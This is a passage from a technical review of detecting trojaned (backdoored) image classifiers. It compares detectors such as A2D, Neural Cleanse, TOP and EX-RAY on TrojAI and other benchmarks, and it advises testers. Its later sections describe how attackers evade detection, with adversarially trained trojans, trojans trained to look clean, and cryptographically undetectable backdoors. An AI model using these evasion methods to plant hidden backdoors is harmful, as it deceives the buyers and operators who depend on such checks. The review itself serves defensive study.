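$$S=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{perturbed}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

Next, the tester uses projected gradient descent to perturb clean images against the substitute, raising the limit $\varepsilon$ on the change to each pixel value until the substitute's own $S$ is close to 1, usually at least 0.99. The substitute then gets almost every perturbed image wrong. The tester sends the clean and perturbed images to the suspect, calculates $S$ from the suspect's labels, and classifies the suspect as trojaned if $S$ reaches a cut-off. Fares and Nandakumar found that a cut-off between 0.6 and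 0.7 worked for all their datasets.

Suppose the suspect's accuracy is 0.90 on the clean images and 0.27 on the perturbed ones. Its sensitivity is $(0.90-0.27)/0.90=0.70$, so A2D classifies it as trojaned at any cut-off in that range, though only just at 0.7. If accuracy had fallen only to 0.40, the sensitivity would be 0.56, and A2D would not flag the network. Dividing by the clean accuracy makes weaker networks comparable with stronger ones. A network whose accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.18 loses 42 percentage points instead of 63, but its sensitivity is also 0.70.

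According to Fares and Nandakumar, A2D needs at least 100 perturbed images to be reliable. With the matching clean images, that makes 200 queries, far fewer than AEVA needs. But with 100 images, the 95% margin of error on a sensitivity of 0.70 is about 0.1 either way, as wide as the whole range of recommended cut-offs. If the tester has more images, using them would narrow the margin with little extra effort.

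The method needs only one substitute network, far fewer than the thousands of reference networks MNTD needs, but it still requires a cut-off. Fares and Nandakumar chose the cut-off that gave the fewest false alarms on networks whose status they knew. With it, they reported accuracies from 80%, for blended triggers on chest X-rays, to 100%. A tester with only one suspect network can't choose a cut-off this way and has to rely on the recommended range.

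#### Whether the perturbation uses the backdoor

Fares and Nandakumar also tried to find out why the test works by recording trojaned networks' activations for a clean image, the same image with the trigger, and the same image with an adversarial perturbation. They picked the 10,000 neurons that changed most with the trigger and the 10,000 that changed most with the perturbation. Then they divided the number of neurons the two sets share by the number in at least one of them. If the sets share 5,000 neurons, for example, the result is 5,000 divided by 15,000, or 0.33.

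Trojaned networks tended to have more overlap than clean ones on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, though the gap depended on the design and the attack. Fares and Nandakumar conclude that the backdoor creates an easy path through the network, which the adversarial search then uses.

The overlap also has a simpler explanation. In a trojaned network, the trigger and the perturbation both change the predicted class, so both should change many neurons in the later layers. In a clean network, only the perturbation changes the class. The trojaned network would therefore show some extra overlap even if the trigger and the perturbation led to the new prediction by different paths. Comparing the trigger with an ordinary change of class, such as replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog, would help separate the two explanations. The experiment also used perturbations computed on the trojaned network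 itself, so it doesn't explain why perturbations from a substitute trained without the trigger should follow the same path.

#### How much the substitute's design matters

A substitute is most useful if it works without knowledge of the suspect's design. Fares and Nandakumar chose the substitute and the suspect from three convolutional designs and tested all nine pairings on two datasets. The table gives the detection accuracy.

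| Dataset | Substitute | PreActResNet suspect | ResNet-18 suspect | VGG16 suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet | 95.7% | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 95.1% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| Traffic signs | PreActResNet | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 97.9% | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Traffic signs | VGG16 | 98.3% | 100.0% | 98.2% |

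Fares and Nandakumar say that matching the substitute's design to the suspect's helps slightly. On average it added only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on traffic signs, and for ResNet-18 suspects a VGG16 substitute did best on both datasets. The choice among the three designs tested hardly matters. However, two of them are closely related, and none is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Fares and Nandakumar say that vision transformers need separate tests.

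Raising the size of the clean set from 2% to 5% of the training data also barely changed the results. Using images from the same source that weren't in the suspect model's training set, which is the more realistic case for a buyer, lowered accuracy only slightly.

A2D can direct a tester to networks that deserve a closer look, although it doesn't recover a trigger or identify a target class. Fares and Nandakumar took nine trojaned CIFAR-10 networks that A2D had flagged and Neural Cleanse had passed as clean. They retrained each one to ignore the most suspicious trigger from the Neural Cleanse search. The attack success rate fell from over 90% to under 10%, and clean accuracy fell by about 10%. For these networks, the search had evidently found something close enough to the trigger, but the outlier rule had not flagged it. Unlike detection with A2D, this repair requires white-box access.

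#### Training a trojaned network to resist perturbations

An attacker who expects A2D might make the trojaned network robust to adversarial perturbations, so that adversarial images made with the substitute no longer fool it. Fares and Nandakumar tried this by training a network to classify both clean and perturbed images correctly while sending triggered images to the target class. The attack success rate dropped substantially. They explain that these goals conflict, because the backdoor requires the network to assign a changed image to the target class, while adversarial training teaches it to keep the image in its original class.

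A strong backdoor conflicts with low sensitivity when the trigger resembles the perturbations used in adversarial training, but a visible patch doesn't have to resemble them. Adversarial training typically limits every pixel to a small change, whereas a patch can replace a few pixels completely, so a network could learn to resist the small changes and still respond to the patch. TrojAI's third round included trojaned networks with adversarial training, and TRODO's designers built more of them. Fares and Nandakumar's claim that an attacker can't combine a strong backdoor with low sensitivity is therefore too general. Their experiment shows that the combination failed under the settings they tried, but an attacker could try others, including weaker adversarial training that lowers the sensitivity just enough to avoid detection.

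## Comparing accuracy, access and cost

A tester's options among these detectors depend on what access the seller allows and how many clean images and known networks the tester has.

| Detector | Access to the suspect | Clean samples | Reference networks | Work per suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weight classifier | weights | none | about 50 per design | one weighted sum |
| Neural Cleanse | gradients | many (one per class was too few) | none | 57 to 912 seconds on small images |
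| Pair search | gradients | 25 to 100 per class | none | 698 seconds for ten classes |
| K-Arm | gradients | 10 or 20 per class in round 3 | none | 1,634 seconds in round 3 |
| FeatureRE | gradients, activations | 10 per class | none | one search per class |
| ABS | gradients, activations | 1 per class | none | a scan of every neuron, then ten searches |
| BAN | gradients | about 500 | none | 56 seconds for ten classes |
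| TRODO | gradients | few or none | 1 clean network | 122 seconds in round 3 |
| TOP | gradients | 10 to 100 per class | 2 to about 275 | one search per image at each strength |
| Cassandra | gradients | 500 | 160 to 800 | about 560 seconds |
| TrinityAI | gradients, activations | 10 to 100 per class | about 800 | one pass per image, then many changes to the last layer's input |
| Litmus patterns | scores | none | 1,000 to 2,000 | 10 queries |
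| MNTD | scores | 2% of the training data | 256 to 4,096 | 10 queries |
| AEVA | labels | 40 per class | some, to set the cut-off | over 720,000 queries for ten classes |
| A2D | labels | 2% of the training data | 1 substitute network | about 200 queries |

White-box access mainly reduces the need for reference networks or a huge number of queries. Seven of the white-box detectors can test a suspect network with at most one reference network. Among the query-only detectors, only A2D works without many reference networks or many queries, so its accuracy matters a great deal to testers who don't have the weights.

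The times are only a rough guide, because they come from different hardware, settings and networks. Zhang and colleagues report about 560 seconds per network for Cassandra on one graphics processor, and about 12 hours to compute the perturbations and train the classifier for round 1 on a server with six. These figures are somewhat inconsistent, since 1,000 networks at 560 seconds each would take six processors about 26 hours. The longer estimate is safer for planning. Neither reported figure includes training the 1,000 reference networks, which NIST had already trained.

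Computing time can also rule out a detector. In TrojAI's round 10, whose networks locate objects in a scene, trojan detectors had ten minutes per network. Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took 50 hours on average, 300 times the limit. An object-detection network makes predictions for many boxes in each image, and the trigger could affect any of them. A team at Purdue University built ODSCAN for this task. It starts with all the boxes, soon narrows the search to those with unusually high confidence in the target class, and finishes in a few hundred seconds.

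The Purdue team's K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse. It works on one class at a time and prioritises classes whose triggers are small or shrinking quickly. A search that discarded classes by trigger size alone could have dropped the target class in one TrojAI network, because its trigger was larger than those of many clean classes until the fifth round.

### Results on TrojAI's first three rounds

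Sikka and colleagues ran three earlier detectors on the same networks as TrinityAI, and Huster and Ekwedike tested TOP on the same rounds. The table gives the AUCs, with standard deviations over five random splits for every detector except TOP.

| Detector | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrinityAI, best variant | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.03 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
| Cassandra, rerun | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.59 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.03 |
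| Neural Cleanse, rerun | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.04 | 0.61 ± 0.06 |
| Litmus patterns, rerun | 0.55 ± 0.06 | – | – |
| TOP, by its designers | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The TrinityAI row shows the best of four variants in each round. Choosing the best variant makes little difference, because the transformer with integrated gradients alone would give 0.89, 0.75 and 0.72.

Sikka and colleagues describe TrinityAI's gains over earlier methods as consistent and about 10%. In their results, the gain was that large only in round 2, where TrinityAI led Neural Cleanse by 0.13 and Cassandra by 0.17. It led Cassandra by 0.02 in round 1 and 0.01 in round 3, both less than one standard deviation, and trailed it by 0.01 on a set of digit networks.

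Cassandra did better on the adversarially trained networks of round 3 than on the round 2 networks, though its round 2 scores varied widely. Sikka and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a universal perturbation more likely to activate the backdoor. This agrees with the programme's original reasoning but is in some tension with their argument that such training can hide a trojan from perturbation-based detectors.

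TOP's row isn't directly comparable with the others. Sikka and colleagues trained TrinityAI on 80% of each round's public training networks, validated it on 10% and tested it on the other 10%, or about 100 networks per split. Huster and Ekwedike calibrated TOP on a quarter of the training networks and tested it on NIST's separate test sets of 100, 144 and 288 networks. TrinityAI therefore learned from about three times as many networks, which makes TOP's higher scores in rounds 2 and 3 more impressive.

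But TOP includes a search designed specifically for filter triggers, while TrinityAI computed the same features in every round. TOP's same-round AUCs were also lower in its cross-round experiment, and using those would shrink its lead over TrinityAI from 0.09 to 0.02 in round 2 and from 0.11 to 0.04 in round 3.

Some of the differences could also be chance. With 100 test networks, an AUC of 0.87 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.07, so the round 1 results don't show whether TOP is more or less accurate than TrinityAI or Cassandra. With 288 networks, an AUC of 0.83 has a margin of about ±0.05. The evidence favours TOP in rounds 2 and 3, but settling the question would require running both detectors with the same reference and test networks.

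### Why reruns of one detector disagree

According to Sikka and colleagues, Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing on round 1. Zhang and colleagues measured its accuracy on the same round at 74.0%, and the DISTIL paper later reported 72.1%. The difference between AUC and accuracy is unlikely to explain the gap. Half of the networks are trojaned, so a detector that answers only yes or no has an AUC equal to its accuracy. An accuracy of 74% would therefore normally go with an AUC of at least about 0.74. The AUC could be as low as 0.50, the level of guessing, only if the scores ranked trojaned networks below clean ones almost every time on each side of the cut-off.

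The teams probably ran the search differently. A tester chooses the number of images, the number of steps and the penalty on the mask's size, and Sikka and colleagues changed the settings for each dataset. They attribute the better results in rounds 2 and 3 to the larger number of classes, which gives the outlier rule more sizes to compare. With only five classes in round 1, small differences between searches could easily change the verdict.

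Other detectors also did worse when a rival team ran them. Litmus patterns had an AUC of 1.00 on digit networks in their designers' tests and 0.54 in Sikka and colleagues' tests, although the two sets of networks were different. Cassandra's AUC of 0.88 on round 1 is lower than its designers' accuracy of 92.0% would suggest. Researchers know their own detector best and have more reason to tune it. A new detector's lead of 0.1 over a rerun rival is therefore weak evidence that it is better, given that results for Neural Cleanse on the same round can differ by more than 0.2.

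### A2D's benchmark

The same caution applies to A2D. Fares and Nandakumar, who designed it, reran five earlier detectors and compared them with A2D on 18 combinations of dataset and attack. A2D only needs to query the model, but it was the most accurate in 15 combinations, ahead of the white-box detectors. It tied with FeatureRE in one and came second in two. The table shows the accuracy of A2D and four of the others on CIFAR-10.

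| Trigger | Trojaned networks | A2D | Cassandra | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | MNTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 50 | 93.0% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 88.0% | 68.9% |
| Blended picture | 50 | 86.6% | 85.0% | 66.0% | 90.0% | 68.7% |
| Warped image | 20 | 100.0% | 57.5% | 70.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Visible pattern, different for each image | 20 | 95.0% | 62.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 64.3% |
| Patch planted without changing labels | 20 | 95.0% | 85.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 57.2% |
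| Faint wave pattern | 20 | 100.0% | 60.0% | 90.0% | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| Invisible pattern, different for each image | 20 | 100.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 71.0% |

On ordinary patches, Cassandra came within 2 points of A2D, and on traffic-sign networks with patches it scored 99.0% to A2D's 96.8%. A2D's advantage is on triggers that are harder to see or that change from image to image. Fares and Nandakumar explain that scores of about 50% mostly came from detectors that labeled every network clean. They left out K-Arm because they consider FeatureRE clearly superior, although K-Arm did slightly better than FeatureRE on patches in FeatureRE's own tests.

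BAN's experiment also tested Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE on CIFAR-10, so it provides a partial check. Converting its counts to accuracy on equal numbers of clean and trojaned networks gives 78% for Neural Cleanse and 81% for FeatureRE on warped images, fairly close to the 70% and 75% in Fares and Nandakumar's experiment. On patches, however, Neural Cleanse scored 97% in BAN's experiment and only 74% in theirs. Neural Cleanse therefore does seem weak on warped images, but its poor result on patches may come from the way Fares and Nandakumar ran it.

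The samples were small. If the warped-image test used 20 clean and 20 trojaned networks, Cassandra classified 23 of the 40 correctly, Neural Cleanse 28 and A2D all 40. Chance can't plausibly explain such a gap, but a detector that found all 20 trojaned networks could still miss up to 14% of them in the long run, at 95% confidence.

#### How the cut-off was chosen

Fares and Nandakumar chose their cut-off to minimise false alarms on the same networks they used to measure accuracy. This tends to inflate the accuracy figures, because a cut-off chosen in advance would rarely fit those networks so well. They must also have used another criterion, because a cut-off above every network's score would give no false alarms but would find no trojans.

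The cut-off may even have varied with the attack, but a tester can't adjust the cut-off to suit an attack without knowing what the attack is. On CIFAR-10, A2D wrongly flagged 6.8% of clean networks in the tests with patches and blended pictures, and none in the other five tests. A clean network's score doesn't depend on which attack the tester is looking for, so either the cut-off or the set of clean networks must have changed between tests.

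The AUCs don't depend on a cut-off, but some of them conflict with the accuracies. For warped images on CIFAR-10, the paper gives an accuracy of 100% and an AUC of 0.969, but the AUC must be 1 if a cut-off separates trojaned from clean networks perfectly. For visible patterns that differ for each image, A2D found 90% of the trojaned networks without a false alarm, which implies an AUC of at least 0.90, but the paper gives 0.862. Averaging over several runs couldn't produce these mismatches, so the two measures probably come from different sets of networks.

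The AUCs are the safer guide to A2D's performance. They range from 0.86 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.95 to 1.00 on traffic signs, which is still very good for a test that needs only labels. A2D also did well on chest X-rays, a two-class task, with 80% accuracy for blended triggers, 87.5% for warped images and 100% for patterns that differ for each image. Expected transferability, the white-box measure designed for two-class networks, was 75%, 50% and 50% accurate for the same three trigger types.

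White-box access can still help, because a tester with the weights can also run A2D, and Fares and Nandakumar describe a version that uses them. Their benchmark compares what detectors measure more than it compares levels of access. Comparing AEVA with Neural Cleanse isolates the effect of access better, because their designs are similar. AEVA's AUC on CIFAR-10 patches was only 0.05 lower than Neural Cleanse's, so the main drawback of working from labels was the number of queries.

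### Tests on hidden networks

NIST's tests avoid some of these problems because each team ran its own detector and NIST measured the result on networks the team had never seen. The table gives the AUC, followed by the cross-entropy, of three teams' trigger-inversion detectors in TrojAI's first four rounds.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91, 0.30 | – | – |
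| 2 | 0.91, 0.34 | 0.88, 0.47 | 0.71, 6.19 |
| 3 | 0.92, 0.32 | 0.91, 0.37 | 0.65, 1.54 |
| 4 | 0.90, 0.32 | 0.93, 0.34 | 0.61, 1.35 |

Purdue's AUC barely changed between rounds, although TrinityAI and TOP did worse in rounds 2 and 3 than in round 1. Filters, more classes and adversarial training therefore do not necessarily make trojans harder to find, at least for a team that can adapt its detector to each round. Purdue also met the programme's cross-entropy goal in all four rounds. Indiana's cross-entropy of 6.19 is about nine times that of a detector that always outputs 0.5, so some of its predictions must have been confident and wrong.

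These scores may be somewhat optimistic. According to IARPA, teams developed their detectors step by step and saw their results on a public leaderboard, so they could keep whatever scored well. Reese and colleagues' table doesn't show whether the figures come from the test set or from the holdout set that NIST kept to check for this. It also lists teams instead of detectors, so SRI's 0.88 in round 2 can't be credited to TrinityAI, which scored 0.76 in its own paper.

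#### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the networks grew larger. It gave acceptable results in more than half of the rounds.

Inversion beat weight analysis in some rounds but not in others. In round 11, SRI's inversion detector had an AUC of 0.86, well below that of the linear weight classifier, but in round 13 ODSCAN scored far higher than the same classifier. The Purdue team explains this variation by comparing the two object-detection rounds. Round 10 used one dataset and two network designs, which favoured classifiers trained on reference networks, while round 13 varied both. The linear classifier's high score in round 10 fits this explanation well.

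More reference networks can help inversion too. SRI's TopoTrigger searches for several different candidate triggers, each with few separate pieces, then uses a trained classifier to decide whether any of them indicates a trojan. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training networks, so a buyer with 100 reference networks would need 900 more to gain about another 10%.

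The organisers also tested how detectors responded to changes in the networks. Many coped with a new network design or dataset but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of training epochs, the network's accuracy and the type of trigger. A good result on one kind of change is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another. This is a problem for buyers, who can see a network's design but seldom know how the seller trained it. Cassandra, by contrast, was noticeably less accurate on unfamiliar designs.

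Stacking several detectors usually improved results on the test networks, and combinations drawn from different teams did better than those from a single team. The gains on the holdout networks were less reliable. Moving to a new kind of task, such as from images to text, took each team significant extra work even when the general idea stayed the same.

Distillation was one of the programme's most successful methods for a tester with a single network. The tester trains several "student" networks to imitate the suspect, then uses a statistical test on their L1 norms to look for discrepancies with the original. Reese and colleagues also report that most teams adapted their detectors to work with few or no trojaned examples.

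### Choosing a test

These results suggest the following procedure for an image classifier:

1. **Find out what the seller will provide.** Ask for the weights even if the network will run as a service, because they allow many more tests and remove the cost of queries. Ask also for the name of any public network the seller started from, and for the training settings.
2. **With the weights but no reference networks, start with trigger inversion.** K-Arm is a good choice for patches that work on every class, and the pair search for backdoors with one source class. FeatureRE suits filters, and it is also safer than an outlier rule when the network has only a few classes. With one image per class, use ABS.
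3. **Add a test that measures something else.** BAN disturbs the neurons and TRODO perturbs unfamiliar images, so they may catch a trigger that the inversion search can't represent. At the published speeds, the pair search, BAN and TRODO together take about 15 minutes for a small ten-class network. If one clean and one trojaned network of a similar kind are available, TOP is another option.
4. **With many similar suspects, consider making reference networks.** If the seller fine-tuned a known public network, train about 50 copies of it, plant varied triggers in half of them, and use the linear classifier to decide which suspects to examine first. Keep some of the copies out of training to measure its accuracy.
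5. **With queries only, start with A2D.** Use several hundred images if possible. If A2D gives an unclear answer and queries are free, as they are for a copy running on the tester's own device, try AEVA. MNTD makes sense only for a large number of suspects with the same number of classes.
6. **Try the chosen detectors on known networks before trusting them.** Train at least one clean network for the same task and one with a planted trigger, preferably with a single source class. A detector that can't tell these two apart is either badly configured or unsuited to the task, and the conflicting results for Neural Cleanse show how easily that can happen.
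7. **Check any trigger that a search recovers.** Add it to clean images that the search didn't use and measure how many change to the suspected target class. Record which trigger types and source classes the tests covered, so that whoever relies on a "clean" verdict knows which backdoors could still be there.

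## False alarms and attackers who plan for the test

How far to trust an alarm depends on how common trojaned networks are, as well as on the detector. Suppose 100 networks out of 10,000 are trojaned, and a detector catches 90% of the trojaned networks and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only 8% of its alarms are correct. In general, the share of correct alarms is

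$$\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi+q\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of networks that are trojaned, $s$ the detection rate and $q$ the false-alarm rate. On a benchmark where half the networks are trojaned, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. AUC gives no warning of this, because it compares one trojaned network with one clean one and so doesn't depend on $\pi$. The true share among purchased or downloaded networks is unknown, and may be well below 1%.

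A detector's probabilities need the same correction. If a detector calibrated on a benchmark where half the networks are trojaned gives a network a 90% probability of being trojaned, the odds are 9 to 1. When 1% of networks are trojaned, the tester has to multiply these odds by 1/99, which again gives a probability of 8%. A probability of 99% becomes 50%.

At this prevalence, a detector that catches 90% of trojans can wrongly flag only 0.9% of clean networks if half of its alarms are to be correct. Few experiments include enough clean networks to measure such a low rate. BAN had no false alarms on 60 clean networks, but at 95% confidence its long-run false-alarm rate could be as high as 4.9%. At that rate, five out of six alarms would be false.

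A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. If two tests with the rates above made independent errors, counting only the networks flagged by both would raise the share of correct alarms to 45%. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, because some clean networks have backdoor-like weaknesses that trigger many kinds of test.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, define a natural backdoor as a fixed way of changing an input that makes a normally trained network choose a particular wrong class, although a person would still recognise the right one. Unlike the usual universal perturbation, it has a target class and may be plainly visible.

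They searched 56 networks downloaded from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every network. In one network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels made the network assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. The patch covered 0.9% of the image, while a planted patch shown for comparison covered 4.6%. In a network that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

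On 20 CIFAR-10 networks, the average success rate was 88% for natural patches, 68% for filters and 32% for warps. Each network's figure is for the most vulnerable of the five or six target classes tried. The total of 315 also includes triggers that replace half the picture with part of an image from another class. These worked almost every time, but they fit the definition poorly because a person might also choose that class.

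Tao and colleagues counted a natural trigger only if it was no larger than its planted counterpart, so a cut-off on trigger size can't separate the two kinds in the cases they counted. *Universal Soldier* (2023) suggests why the problem varies between datasets. On simple digits, the planted trigger is a stronger feature than any feature of the classes themselves, so the search finds it. On traffic signs or larger datasets, some ordinary class features may be strong enough to produce perturbations about as small as the planted trigger's.

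Three existing detectors found far fewer of the natural backdoors: 24 for Neural Cleanse, 53 for ABS and 65 for DualTanh. Each of these finds is a false alarm if the tester is looking only for planted backdoors, but a tester who wants to know whether any small patch can fool the network would miss at least 250 weaknesses with any of the three.

Neural Cleanse raised many false alarms on TrojAI's networks. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that it flagged 332 of the 552 clean networks in round 2 (60%) and 180 of the 276 trojaned networks with polygon triggers (65%). If 1% of networks were trojaned, a network flagged at these rates would have only a 1.1% chance of being trojaned.

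Similar classes caused some of these errors. In one clean network, two of the signs were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre, and ABS recovered a "trigger" that resembled the symbol. The number of errors also depended on the size limit for the search. The planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, and with the limit set at 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged over 400 of the 552 clean networks.

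### Telling natural triggers from planted ones

EX-RAY checks whether a recovered trigger consists of the features that normally distinguish the two classes. Let $g$ compute the activations of a late layer and $h$ turn them into a prediction, as in FeatureRE. For images $x_s$ from the source class and $x_t$ from the target class, EX-RAY looks for the smallest mask $m$ over neurons that satisfies

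$$h\big((1-m)\odot g(x_s)+m\odot g(x_t)\big)=t,\qquad h\big((1-m)\odot g(x_t)+m\odot g(x_s)\big)=s$$

Copying the masked activations from either class to the other must therefore flip the prediction. EX-RAY then finds a second mask in the same way, using source images with and without the recovered trigger. If the masks overlap substantially, it treats the trigger as natural and dismisses the alarm.

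Liu and colleagues applied this check to triggers recovered by ABS and compared it with attribution methods. They used integrated gradients and a related method, DeepLift, to select the 10% of neurons most important to the prediction, and the check then compared those neurons' activations on triggered images with their activations on real target images. The table shows how many networks each combination flagged.

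| Check after ABS | Round 2 polygons: trojaned, of 276 | Round 2: clean, of 552 | Round 3 filters: trojaned, of 252 | Round 3: clean, of 504 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 254 | 218 | 213 | 334 |
| Integrated gradients | 172 | 29 | 52 | 41 |
| DeepLift | 152 | 11 | 78 | 67 |
| EX-RAY | 198 | 19 | 149 | 39 |

EX-RAY has the highest accuracy in both rounds, but the best choice also depends on how common trojans are. If 1% of networks were trojaned, 2% of alarms on round 2 polygons would be correct with ABS alone, 17% with EX-RAY and 22% with DeepLift, but DeepLift would miss more trojans than EX-RAY. On round 3 filters, EX-RAY would miss fewer trojans than DeepLift and have a higher share of correct alarms, 7% compared with 2%.

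Liu and colleagues explain that attribution finds the neurons that matter for one class, while EX-RAY finds those that distinguish two classes. EX-RAY also worked on NIST's hidden test networks. In round 2, adding it to ABS raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.89.

The check fails when a planted trigger resembles a real difference between the classes. In one trojaned network, one of the source and target signs had a red border and the other had a white one, and the trigger was a red polygon, so EX-RAY classified the trigger as natural. It also mistakes natural differences for planted triggers when two classes are so alike that almost any small change turns one into the other, because the change needn't resemble either class.

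A tester could also try a recovered trigger on a clean network that was trained separately. If the trigger works there too, it is probably natural, since a planted trigger should do little to a network that someone else trained on clean data. Tao and colleagues built natural triggers using three CIFAR-10 networks, then tried them on five others with different designs. Most still worked on over 70% of images, which suggests that the shared training data is the main cause. If a trigger fails to transfer, that is weaker evidence that it was planted, because Tao and colleagues fitted their triggers to three networks at once, and a natural trigger fitted only to the suspect network may not transfer as well.

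### Whether the difference matters

Liu and colleagues argue that a user should discard a network with a planted backdoor but can still use one with a natural backdoor carefully, since some confusion between similar classes is unavoidable. Tao and colleagues stress that an attacker can exploit either kind. A buyer deciding whether to trust a seller needs to know whether somebody planted the backdoor, but an operator whose cameras read signs in public places has to worry about any sticker that fools the network, whatever the backdoor's origin.

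Liu and colleagues also found natural backdoors harder to remove than planted ones. They retrained five clean and five trojaned networks to ignore the triggers they had recovered, then searched for triggers again. The average trigger size grew by 78 for planted backdoors but only 34 for natural ones. Tao and colleagues had more success by generating new patches throughout retraining. This cut the success rate of natural patches on one network from 95% to 27%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. The success rate of filters fell only from 48% to 36%.

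Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, show that people who don't know the attacker's trigger can find others that work just as well. They made each poisoned classifier less sensitive to noise, computed large adversarial perturbations for it, and had a person pick out suspicious patches of colour from the results.

They tried this on six ImageNet classifiers, each with two or five classes, poisoned in three different ways. In all six, the best new trigger beat the planted one by 4 to 17 percentage points. On 20 sampled networks with polygon triggers from each TrojAI round, the new triggers' average success rate ranged from 99% in round 0 to 82% in round 3. Many of the new triggers looked quite unlike the original. Anyone with the weights may therefore be able to exploit a poisoned network.

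Sun and colleagues also asked 15 people with basic knowledge of machine learning to judge whether 50 TrojAI networks were trojaned, with five people using each method. Those who saw perturbations of the noise-resistant classifiers were right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary adversarial perturbations and 52%, close to guessing, for saliency maps of clean images. The groups were small, but the saliency-map result is a reason not to rely on a quick look at attribution maps.

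The patches that Sun and colleagues' participants made with the first method fooled poisoned networks on 97% of images and clean ones on only 6%. Tao and colleagues did fool clean networks, but they optimised each pattern directly over 100 or more images, while the participants cut pieces from a few pictures by hand. The cruder method is useful for detection because it rarely fools clean networks, but a thorough search can still find patterns that do.

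### Trojans trained to look clean

An attacker may not need to try to avoid detection, since triggers that apply a filter or work on only one source class already defeat several of the detectors described earlier. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, tested what happens when attackers do try. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, describe trojaned networks trained to stay similar to clean ones and to respond only to the exact trigger. This training discourages the alternative triggers that Sun and colleagues found in ordinary poisoned networks.

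In one part of the competition, teams trained trojaned digit networks to evade three known detectors, and the organisers scored each entry by the highest AUC that any of the detectors achieved. Ordinary trojans scored 0.94, the organisers' own evasive trojans 0.74, and the best three entries between 0.49 and 0.54. The entries had to keep an attack success rate above 97%, so evasion doesn't always weaken the backdoor as it did in the A2D paper's experiment.

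The scores somewhat overstate the evasion because the competition rewarded teams for pushing the AUCs of two fixed-rule detectors below 0.5. A tester could have reversed those detectors' scores and done better than chance. Mazeika and colleagues say that, even allowing for this, the winning entries evaded detection better than the organisers' trojans. The third detector, MNTD, fell to chance level even though the organisers trained it on the submitted networks.

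New detectors nevertheless found the evasive trojans almost perfectly. The table gives the AUC for networks made with the organisers' method and for the final round, which used digit networks made with one of the winning evasion methods. In both cases, half the networks were trojaned.

| Detector | Organisers' trojans, four datasets | Final round, digits |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.74 | 0.60 |
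| MNTD | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| ABS | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Best new detector | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The winning teams in both rounds used classifiers that read the weights directly. One computed simple summary statistics for each layer, and another treated the weights as a long series of numbers. MNTD uses only a network's outputs, so these results are strong evidence that the weights can reveal a trojan even when the network's behaviour looks clean. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to plant a trojan without leaving much trace in the weights.

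A buyer can't count on the same success. In the first of the two tests, the teams had labelled examples of networks trojaned by the method they had to detect, while a buyer facing a new method has none. Most winning teams also used different detectors for different datasets and designs. The alarms would also be hard to check by hand. In a separate task, the best team named the target class correctly for 98.6% of trojaned networks, but its predicted trigger positions overlapped the true ones by only 28% on average (the shared area divided by the combined area).

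An attacker can also target the step that removes false alarms. Liu and colleagues trained trojaned networks whose activations on triggered images resembled those on real target images. ABS with EX-RAY still flagged every trojaned network, but only because the tester loosened the settings. As the attack grew stronger, this raised the false alarm rate on 20 clean networks from zero to 65%. The strongest usable version of the attack also cut the trojaned network's accuracy from 89% to 82%. A milder version raised the false alarm rate to 20% and cut accuracy by one percentage point.

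### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The competition can't show whether some better evasion method would defeat every detector. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, approach that question with cryptography. They call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient test $D$ satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde f)=1]-\Pr[D(f)=1]\big|\le \eta$$

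where $\tilde f$ is a backdoored network, $f$ is an honestly trained one, and $D$ outputs 1 to raise an alarm. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. The bound $\eta$ is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any such power grows. The two probabilities are the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so a test that catches 90% of these backdoors must also flag almost 90% of clean networks. Its AUC is practically 0.5.

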